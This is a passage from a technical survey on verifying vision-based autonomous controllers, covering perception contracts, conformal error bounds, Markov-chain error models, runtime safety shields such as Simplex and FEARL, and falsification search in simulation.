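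The controllers have six layers and take colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding Acrobot's images took 26 s per time step at 100 × 100 and 5 s at 25 × 25. The bounds on the arm's state remained useful for several steps and then widened, most of all for the second link.

Someone still has to divide the scene into parts and know what each part looks like. That is easy in a simulator, where a link is always the same coloured bar. Pedestrians' limbs move and differ from person to person, so a street scene would need a catalogue of parts that nobody could show to be complete. Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

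### A trained image generator

Developers can train a network to produce images instead of deriving them from geometry. They usually use a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator takes a state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, and outputs an image. The latent variables represent everything the state doesn't specify, such as light and weather. The generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones.

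Sydney Katz (not the Katz who was lead author of *Reluplex*), Corso and colleagues used such a generator in 2022 to verify a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network from state to command, as in the landing example, but here the generator has learned the appearance of the scene from images. The requirement "the network recognises every image of a car 5 m ahead" has no precise meaning, but a tool can check the requirement "the network recognises every image that this generator can produce for a car 5 m ahead".

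Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025), repeated the taxiing analysis and reduced its approximation error. The original method divides the states into a grid of 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, it bounds the steering command and then the next position, and marks every cell that the aircraft might reach. Like the interval bounds on the small braking network, these bounds lose the connection between state and command, which enlarges the set of states marked as reachable. Marking whole cells enlarges it further at every step.

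Cai and colleagues kept the connection by analysing the network and the equations of motion together. They also chained two control steps before rounding to whole cells. α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 verification competition, could not do this for the taxiing system because its first rough bound on the steering angle was so wide that the tangent in the steering equation became infinite. They instead used a tool that tracks the dependence exactly.

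The aircraft started anywhere within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the right heading. Every version of the analysis proved that the aircraft ends up near the centreline, but the versions differed in precision. The final set had 661 cells with the original method and 240 with the improved one.

### The emergency-braking proof

Cai and colleagues also verified a simulated car that approaches a stopped vehicle and brakes using camera images. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. For a controller with convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, simulations produced collisions from 3,463 cells, leaving 6,537 to verify.

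When the method rounded after every step, it proved none of the cells safe, not even for a car 60 m away that was barely moving. At 0.3 m/s, a car covers 1.5 cm between control updates, which are 0.05 s apart. But the analysis allows the car to start at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, so it can cross into the next cell. The analysis then treats the car as being anywhere in that cell, which is 0.6 m deep, so it can cross into another at the next update. After a hundred updates, the car's possible positions extend to the obstacle. When the method rounded only after every third step, it proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

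Fewer updates per second also mean less rounding. Cutting the rate from 20 to 5 per second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, although simulations found slightly more unsafe cells because the car reacted later. The result shows that most of the undecided cells were a product of the method, but making the proof easier is a poor reason to slow down real brakes. At 10 updates per second, the proof settled all but 7.8% of cells for a larger network, which, including the generator, had 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers (the building blocks of transformers).

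These networks are much larger than the ones in the closed-loop competition, but the range of images is probably small, because each of the four latent variables could vary only within ±0.01. The two in the taxiing study ranged over ±0.8. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges and more latent variables will need better tools.

### How many real images does the generator miss?

A proof about a generator does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the condition for extending the proof to those images. For every state and environment, some setting of the latent variables must give an image within a distance ε of the real one. If this holds, and the proof allows every generated image to vary by a further ε, the result also applies to the real camera.

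Ma and colleagues say that in practice the condition depends on having enough training data and a rich enough generator, but neither proves that it holds. A developer can at least estimate how often it fails by collecting real images with known states, keeping them out of training, and searching for the generator's closest match to each. If all of 3,000 independent images have a match within ε, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of images lack one. At ten images a second, that still allows one unmatched image every 100 s on average, and these are likely to cluster in conditions missing from the training images. A larger ε would match more images but make the proof harder.

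Ma and colleagues relax the proof elsewhere. They draw N starting states at random and verify each one for all values of the latent variables over a fixed number of steps. If a share q of them passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

q − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

If all of 1,000 starting states pass, the formula gives 95.7% at 95% confidence. The rule of three would give 99.7%, but it applies only when no sampled state fails. Sampling makes larger problems manageable, and Ma and colleagues used the method to train controllers for simulated landing and for lane following, including on a physical miniature car. The formula accounts only for the choice of starting states, so the result still depends on the condition on the generator.

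### Perception contracts

A perception contract leaves images out of the proof by specifying, for each true state, which estimates the perception network may output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) sets two conditions for a contract. Conformance means the network's estimate always lies in the permitted set, in every environment considered. Correctness means the rest of the system stays safe whichever permitted estimate it receives.

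In the running example, the car needs 19 m to stop from 50 km/h. If the contract allows the network to overestimate the distance by up to 2 m, the estimate may be as high as 21 m when the true gap is 19 m, so the car must brake when the estimate reaches 21 m. If it braked only when the estimate reached 19 m, the true gap could already be 17 m, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

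The margin can make the car brake earlier than necessary. If the network may also underestimate by 2 m, the car will sometimes brake at a true gap of 23 m, for a pedestrian who might have left the path in time. A contract can limit this early braking by allowing different errors in different states. If the error is at most 10% of the distance, the threshold is 19 × 1.1 = 20.9 m. The permitted error at 60 m is then 6 m, which is harmless because the car does not have to brake yet.

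Existing tools can prove correctness because it involves only the control code and the equations of motion. They cannot prove conformance because, as Mitra and colleagues explain, a contract compares the network's output with the true state, which is not one of the network's inputs. Developers therefore fit the contract to data. They collect pairs of true and estimated states from a simulator or instrumented trials, and choose a form for the contract, such as a decision tree or a set of linear bounds. An optimisation program then searches for the contract that agrees with as many pairs as possible while still guaranteeing correctness. The proof does not cover any pairs that violate the contract.

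The same procedure can find the environments in which a system is safe. Developers start with a wide range of environments and fit a contract. If the contract fails either condition, they shrink the range and try again, keeping at least one environment in which the system is known to work. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of automated landing that found safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle this way. For a car, developers could write the resulting range directly into the operational design domain.

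### Using a contract on the road

A monitor in the car cannot check a contract directly, because it has no true state to compare the estimate with.

The inverse contract lists all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. If the estimate can be up to 2 m too high, an estimated gap of 21 m means a true gap of between 19 and 21 m. The method of Miao and colleagues has the controller act as if the riskiest of these states were the true one, which here means braking for a gap of 19 m.

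Miao and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two standard networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe. The other 45, all in fog and rain that they chose for its severity, ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average.

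The inverse contract used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so running it repeatedly on one estimate gives a spread of possible true states. On new data, the spread contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state had fallen outside the spread at some point, so the guarantee did not apply. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller, although all three controllers used the same perception. The correction made all 15 bad-weather scenarios safe with one controller, but only six of 15 with another.

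The guarantee also requires that any action safe in the riskiest state be safe in the less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking behind another vehicle, but it fails for swerving, since a swerve that clears a pedestrian on the right of the lane may hit one standing further left.

Mitra and colleagues also describe a monitor that needs no inverse. Its developers analyse the system without the camera and the network, allow any estimate, and derive which sequences of estimates cannot lead to harm. This condition depends only on the estimates, so a program can check it while the system runs.

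### Error rates as transition probabilities

A contract does not distinguish an error that happens once in a million images from one that happens every second. Another approach is to measure how often each error occurs and calculate the probability of an accident. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The system's network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels.

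They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers. For the heading, the counts give these rates:

| True heading | Network says straight | Network says left | Network says right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

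These rates replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. At each step, the model randomly draws a heading estimate from the row for the true heading, draws a position estimate in the same way, and moves the aircraft as the controller would. A probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all paths on which the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns by more than 35°. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 s. The size of the network does not affect the calculation because only its error rates enter the model.

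The rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the result. This calculation was much slower and did not get beyond four steps in two hours. The intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14%.

They also tested a filter that rejects an image when certain neurons have values typical of large errors. About 82% of the images passed. The network was more accurate on these, and the calculated probability of both failures fell. If too many images in a row fail the check, the system hands control to a fallback such as the pilot.

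The method assumes that the images are a representative sample and that conditions do not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the result an average-case analysis. The model also assumes that the error at each step is independent of earlier errors. By the table, the probability of misreading a straight heading as left three times in a row is therefore 0.304³, or about 3%. If a wet patch or a low sun causes the error, three misreadings in a row could be nearly as common as one. SMIRK's limit on misses per image has the same problem. Mitra and colleagues mention a variant for object detectors that uses separate error rates for different distances, which was applied to a scenario with a car and a pedestrian. This helps with errors that depend on distance, but not with a pedestrian who is hard to see at any distance.

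### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound on the perception error from a sample of past errors, without any assumption about how the errors are distributed. Suppose a developer has 999 measured errors and accepts a 1% chance that the next one exceeds the bound. The rule is to sort the errors and take number

(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990,

counting from the smallest. If the 990th smallest error is 1.6 m, the bound is 1.6 m, and the car in the running example should brake at an estimated 20.6 m.

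If the new error comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being in the first 990. The exact requirement, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new errors would not change their joint probability.

This guarantee holds only on average across the sampled situations, so the bound could still be wrong for every member of a group that makes up 1% of pedestrians.

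It also covers only one new error, while a car makes a new estimate several times a second. For an approach of 50 images, the developer could divide the 1% failure probability equally among them, but a finite bound would then require at least 4,999 calibration errors. A better way is to record the largest error in each of 999 complete drives and use the 990th smallest as the bound. The bound then holds throughout the next drive with 99% probability.

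The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. If the calibration drives took place in dry weather and rain doubles the errors, a new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It will tend to rank near the top, so the bound will fail far more often than 1% of the time, and the calculation will not show that anything is wrong. Retraining the network also invalidates the guarantee. Changing the control code can too, because the car then gets into different states and its camera records different images.

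### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound has to be large enough for the worst states, which makes the reachable set grow quickly everywhere else. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) divides the states into regions and gives each its own bound and a share of the permitted failure probability. If the shares add up to 5%, the chance that any bound fails during a drive is at most 5%. A search program chooses the borders and shares to keep the bounds tight, particularly in regions the system often visits and early in the drive, when an error has the most time to grow. A reachability tool then uses the bounds as worst-case errors.

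Geng and colleagues tested their method on images using Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel greyscale image, and a small second network controls the engine. They recorded 4,000 drives of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They compared the result with an earlier method whose bounds depend on time.

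| Method | Total width of reachable sets | Test drives within the bounds | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds by time (tightest result) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Bounds by state, 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Bounds by state, 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Bounds by state, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were about a fifth narrower but took five times as long to compute, because a set that crosses a border between regions must be analysed separately on each side. With only two regions, the method was worse than the one it was meant to improve on. On a second task, in which a small racing car steers round a corner using laser measurements, the two methods performed almost equally well. Their best reachable sets covered 2.46 and 2.47 m², and the proven distances from the wall were about 21 and 20 cm.

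Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate poor conditions that were absent from the perception network's training data. The bounds still held, so the method can work even when the network's inputs differ from its training images. But the calibration drives had the same blur as the test drives, so the experiment does not show whether the bounds hold when blur appears only after calibration, as it would for a car that drives into fog.

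### Choosing a method

The controller's design limits which of these methods a developer can use. Contracts, error rates and conformal bounds, as described here, all need a perception network that outputs an estimate of the state, and an end-to-end policy doesn't produce one. A developer could instead write a contract for the policy's command, such as "at 50 km/h and a true gap of 19 m or less, the policy brakes fully". But no control code runs after the policy to add a 2 m margin, so the policy itself has to be right. Geometric models and generators work with either design because they include the whole network in the proof, which also limits them to small networks.

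| Method | What has to be true | Network size | Guarantee if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric camera model | The scene contains only parts of known shape and appearance, and the camera behaves as modelled | Small: up to six layers and 100 × 100 pixels in the cases above | No violation for any modelled image, over the steps analysed |
| Image generator | Every real image is close to one that the generator can produce | Moderate: up to 22 convolutional and two attention layers, generator included | No violation for any such image, from the states proved safe |
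| Perception contract | Every estimate stays within the contract | Any, since the proof leaves the network out | No violation |
| Error rates in a Markov chain | The test images are representative, conditions stay the same, and errors do not persist from one image to the next | Any | A probability of violation |
| Conformal prediction | New drives come from the same source as the calibration drives | Any | The reachable sets contain the whole drive with a chosen probability, such as 95% |

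## Guarding the policy while it runs

Most policies for cars and robots are too large to prove safe. Engineers can instead add a runtime shield, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones. The shield's guarantee does not depend on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the shield's proof.

### Switching in time

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the structure that most shields share. A monitor tracks the machine's state and the policy's proposed action, and a switching rule determines whether that action may go ahead. If it may not, a trusted and usually much simpler fallback takes over, such as "brake fully".

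The same structure can guard a human operator, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does for F-16 pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A shield has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The switching rule must keep the system in recoverable states.

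Suppose a pedestrian is standing 25 m ahead of the car in the running example, and the policy keeps driving at 50 km/h. The fallback is full braking, which stops the car in 19 m, including the half-second delay. The shield checks the policy every 0.1 s, during which the car covers 1.4 m. At each check, the shield calculates how far the car would be from the pedestrian at the next check if it let the policy continue.

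| Gap now | Gap at the next check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25.0 m | 23.6 m | Policy continues |
| 23.6 m | 22.2 m | Policy continues |
| 22.2 m | 20.8 m | Policy continues |
| 20.8 m | 19.4 m | Policy continues |
| 19.4 m | 18.1 m | Fallback brakes |

The car stops 0.4 m short of the pedestrian. If the rule tested only the present gap, it would allow one more step, and the car would brake at 18.1 m and hit the pedestrian at 14 km/h. If a pedestrian appears at 15 m, the state is outside the recoverable set from the start, so the shield can only reduce the impact.

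Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance or have the shield simulate the fallback at every check. Hobbs and colleagues find that calculating them in advance becomes intractable for complex systems, while simulations become less accurate the further ahead they look. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can also replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe. If the fallback proposes an unsafe manoeuvre, the system follows the last one that passed the check. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the fallback, as in the paper's case study on collision avoidance within groups of F-16s. On a street, however, the stored manoeuvre stays safe only if pedestrians behave as the check assumed.

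### Simplex, barrier filters and synthesised shields

The Simplex architecture is the simplest design because it either passes on the policy's action or switches to the fallback. It can "chatter", meaning the fallback brakes until the state is safe, the policy accelerates again, and the fallback takes back over. A latched version avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

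A barrier filter makes the same minimal correction as the barrier layer described earlier, but developers add it after training. At 50 km/h with a pedestrian 20 m ahead, the earlier barrier function requires braking of at least 3.4 m/s². If the policy proposes 2 m/s², the filter raises it to 3.4 m/s², but it leaves a proposal of 5 m/s² unchanged.

Hobbs and colleagues expect such filters to intervene smoothly but to need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chattering among the weaknesses of safety filters and favours Simplex where computing power is scarce. A developer should therefore test for chattering with both safety filters and Simplex.

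Engineers can also generate a shield automatically from a temporal-logic specification, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues did in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their program combines the specification with a coarse model of the environment to form a game in which, at each step, the environment makes any move the model allows and the system responds. The program finds every state from which the system can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions in advance or replace an unsafe action the policy has chosen.

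This method can enforce rules about sequences, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". But its guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment can do. For a car, the guarantee fails if the model assumes that pedestrians stay on the kerb and one steps off. Yet if the model allows a pedestrian to appear anywhere at any moment, the shield will hardly let the car move.

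### FEARL

All three designs need a measurement of the gap to the pedestrian, which a camera-based policy may not provide. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a system that takes the safety-relevant measurements from a simpler sensor and divides the policy into two networks. A large model reads the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a summary of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the action based on this summary and readings from a range or position sensor.

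Only the small network has to be verified. The safety property has the form

if s is in R, then the action chosen from (s, z) is not in U(R), for every possible z.

Here s is the sensor reading, R is a set of dangerous readings, U(R) is the set of actions forbidden for those readings, and z is the summary. For example, an indoor robot must not drive forward when its lidar (a laser range sensor) measures less than 0.2 m straight ahead. Because the property covers every possible summary, it holds even if the large model's summary of the scene is completely wrong.

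The small network does not satisfy such properties for every input, so before deployment a verification tool divides the network's input domain into certified and uncertified parts. At runtime, if an input falls in the certified part, the network's action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Corsi and colleagues tested four versions in simulation: one with a dot moving in a square arena, two with a wheeled indoor robot, and one with a four-legged outdoor robot. The two indoor versions used different large models, one of which was SmolVLA, an existing VLA.

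| Version | Certified share of input domain | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

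None of the versions had violations with the shield. Corsi and colleagues describe the disruption to the policy as low, which is fair for three of the versions. The VLA version's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. That version also had a larger certified share than the custom indoor model, so the certified share is a poor predictor of how much shielding will reduce success.

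### Why small corrections can ruin a task

A likely reason for that loss is that a corrected action puts the robot in a situation its training did not cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real robot arm with an obstacle in its path. Without a filter, the VLA π0.5 hit the obstacle in every run but still completed two tasks in 30% and 45% of attempts. A barrier filter prevented all the collisions, but success fell to 5% on both tasks. A second VLA, GR00T N1.5, was less affected by the filter. Its success rate rose from 35% to 40% on one task and fell from 70% to 40% on the other.

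Huang and colleagues then replaced 150 of the 200 training demonstrations with ones that reached the goal along varied paths. With the filter on, π0.5 now succeeded in 65% and 75% of attempts. Demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle raised this to 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this large. The filter was still needed. Without it, policies trained on the new demonstrations collided in 20% and 35% of runs on the first task, and more often with unfamiliar obstacles. Developers who plan to use a shield should therefore train the policy for the situations the shield's corrections will create.

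### Eighteen runs on a real robot

Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of FEARL on a real wheeled robot in an indoor area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 runs, both with and without the shield. It collided in five of 18 runs (27.8%) without the shield and in none with it.

If the shield had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five collisions to none would occur about 4.5% of the time. The runs are therefore reasonable evidence that the shield helps, but there were too few to show how safe the robot is with it. After 18 runs without a collision, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more than in any of the simulations.

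### The limits of the FEARL guarantee

The certificate is probabilistic. In simulation, Corsi and colleagues set the verification tool so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. For the real robot, they lowered the confidence to 97.6% to keep the computation manageable.

A share of volume is also not a share of time. The indoor robot's lidar gives 11 distances between 0 and 3 m, and the certificate counts every combination equally. In a real room, neighbouring distances tend to be similar, so the robot encounters only a small part of that domain. Corsi and colleagues account for this in their bound on the violation rate:

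violation rate ≤ ρ · D · μ,

where ρ is the permitted unsafe share (0.005), μ is the certified share of the domain, and D is the highest density of the robot's visits to any part of it. If the robot visited the whole domain evenly, D would be 1, and the bound for the custom indoor model would be 0.4%. If it spent all its time in a thousandth of the domain, D would be at least 1,000. The bound would then be at least 3.9, which is useless because a rate cannot exceed 1.

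The guarantee also depends on the range sensor. When a lidar ray returns no valid signal, the real robot's software sets its distance to the maximum of 3 m, so a transparent or highly absorbent surface can look like open space. The software also averages each ray over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If someone steps in front of a robot that had 3 m of free space, the average can stay above the 0.2 m threshold until every scan in it shows the person. This delays the shield by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 s. That may be acceptable for a slow robot, but a car at 50 km/h would travel up to 6.9 m in that time.

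The indoor robot's limited set of actions creates a further problem. It can only drive forward, turn left or turn right. When obstacles are close on both sides of its front, the safety properties forbid all three, and it has no "stop" action to use instead.

Finally, many hazards do not show up in distances or positions. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup placed near the edge of a table. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses such cases with a filter that takes a rule in ordinary language. If a trained network estimates that the proposed action would break the rule, the filter switches to another trained policy. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a VLA's internal signals to identify the objects that matter for safety. These filters can address more kinds of hazard, but they depend on learned judgements that may fail. In *Your Model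 Already Knows*, those judgements come from the same network that the filter is meant to guard.

### Perception Simplex

A shield for a car has to detect obstacles without relying on the network it guards. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) use a conventional lidar algorithm that engineers can analyse. It classes a laser point as an obstacle when the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10°. The researchers use the sensor's geometry to derive the smallest obstacle that this test always detects at each distance.

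The algorithm does not identify the obstacle, because it only needs to find where the car can't drive. This avoids one cause of missed hazards. In a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the perception system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of her kept changing.

The shield compares its obstacles with those that the driving software reports. If the software has missed one that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop, the shield brakes. To make sure that braking works, it also limits the car's speed to

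v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the deceleration, L is the delay and D is the distance available for stopping. With a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, Bansal and colleagues get 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for obstacles at least 0.75 m high, which implies a D of about 21 m. Their delay covers only computation. With the half-second delay of the running example, the limit falls to about 52 km/h.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues deleted a stopped vehicle from the driving software's list of objects. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were identical to those of a car that braked from the start. They also ran the lidar algorithm on real recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic check flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the algorithm splitting one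 vehicle in two, leaving no real misses. Many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same objects in successive images, so the effective sample is smaller than that count.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. It also depends on the weather. By one rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, a range of 100 m would shrink to 10 m, and the speed limit would fall to about 44 km/h. In dense fog, the range would shrink to 1 m and the limit would fall to about 13 km/h.

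A more serious gap is that the shield stops braking once the driving software detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer may be better than swerving into other traffic. However, Alpamayo 1.5 often failed in this way, planning too little braking even though its network represented the obstacle. End-to-end policies also may not output a list of objects to compare, so a better check for them is whether the planned path runs into anything the lidar detects.

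### Conformal shielding

Conformal shielding deals with uncertainty about the state, rather than looking for missed objects as Perception Simplex does. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction to make the perception network output a set of possible states instead of one estimate. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

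They tested this method on a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft on a taxiway. The robot has 15 possible combinations of position and heading, and it can steer left, steer right or go straight. It gets "stuck" when no action is safe in every state in the set. With sets that contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot rarely got stuck, and it failed less often and succeeded more often than with an ordinary shield that assumed perfect perception. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

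Scarbro and colleagues also prove a bound for a robot that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, the bound over 30 steps is 96%, so a useful guarantee would need a much smaller λ. They leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that adding the shield, like any change to the control code, can invalidate the calibration.

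### Choosing a fallback

A fallback has to end in a state the machine can safely maintain. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can often come to rest, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe circle to fly and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit.

Even for a car, stopping can be dangerous. If the car in the running example brakes fully, a car 10 m behind with equally good brakes will hit it if the driver takes 1 s to react. Stopping on a level crossing or in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Leaving the lane can also create one, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing. The fallback therefore often needs more than one manoeuvre and a rule for choosing between them.

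A system with more manoeuvres is harder to verify. The F-16's Auto GCAS has only one, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, which pilots already know from training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine. Separate shields can also conflict, for instance when escaping the ground takes an aircraft into a forbidden zone. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, while an integrated design searches for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers but costs more to develop.

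### Limiting false interventions

The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Its developers blocked automatic recovery during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a supporting subsystem had failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

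The main way to limit false interventions is to wait until just before it would be too late for the fallback to work. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt it was necessary. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.

The shield can safely wait to intervene only if its measurements are accurate. Like a controller that relies on a perception contract, it must intervene earlier to allow for any error in the measured gap. More accurate sensors can therefore reduce both missed hazards and false braking.

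### Who may override the shield

An F-16 pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, start one manually, choose smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. These options helped pilots trust it. They are also reasonable because an alert pilot may have information that the system lacks, and an unconscious pilot cannot turn it off.

A learned policy should not have this power, because the shield's guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the policy outputs. By this standard, Perception Simplex gives the unverified driving software too much influence, since that software can release the emergency brake by reporting the obstacle. The developer of a driverless car also has to decide whether a passenger or a remote operator may release the brakes, and what that person must be able to see before doing so.

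Auto GCAS records data about every activation, and a shield for a learned policy should do the same. If the shield intervenes more often after retraining, the new policy may be less safe than the old one, even if the shield has prevented every collision so far.

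## Searching for failures in simulation

Proofs and shields miss many possible failures, so developers also run the whole controller in a simulator and look for scenarios in which it breaks its specification. This directed search is called falsification. Engineers can replay and study the failing drives it finds, but a search that finds no failure gives little evidence about the scenarios it did not try.

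### The search loop

The work runs in a cycle:

1. Describe a family of scenarios by a few parameters and their ranges.
2. Choose a score that falls as the system approaches a violation, usually the specification's robustness score.
3. Let a program choose parameter values, run the simulation and use the score to choose the next values.
4. Rerun each failure to see whether it recurs.
5. Group the failures by cause.
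6. Repair the system, for example by retraining the network.
7. Search again, including in scenarios that worked before the repair.

For the running example, suppose the car starts 60 m from a parked van. A pedestrian walks out from behind the van and stops in the car's path. The parameters are when the pedestrian starts walking, the walking speed, the distance walked out of sight, and the light. The score is the distance left when the car stops, negative if it overshoots. Suppose also that the policy takes 0.5 s to brake fully at noon and 0.7 s at dusk. The search program receives only the scores, not these braking times.

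| Start time | Walking speed | Hidden walk | Light | Gap when visible | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | Noon | 39.2 m | +20.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | Noon | 25.3 m | +6.3 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m | Noon | 21.8 m | +2.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.2 m/s | 1.7 m | Noon | 19.5 m | +0.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.2 m/s | 1.7 m | Dusk | 19.5 m | −2.3 m |

The last run ends in a collision at 22 km/h. The policy is at fault, because a car that responded in 0.5 s would have stopped half a metre short.

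The program could get a lower score by starting the pedestrian 0.4 s later. At noon the score would be −5.1 m, but the pedestrian would appear at 13.9 m, where no braking could prevent the collision. A search that only minimises the score will tend towards unavoidable collisions like this one. Developers can avoid this by subtracting the score for the best possible braking.

The score can also jump. If the pedestrian starts after 2.9 s, the car has already passed and the scenario is safe again. A search that only moves toward lower scores can get stuck on the wrong side of such a jump, so most tools offer several search methods. Random sampling and the more evenly spaced Halton sequence cover the whole range. The cross-entropy method runs a batch, keeps the runs with the lowest scores, and draws the next batch mostly from values close to theirs.

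### Scenic and VerifAI

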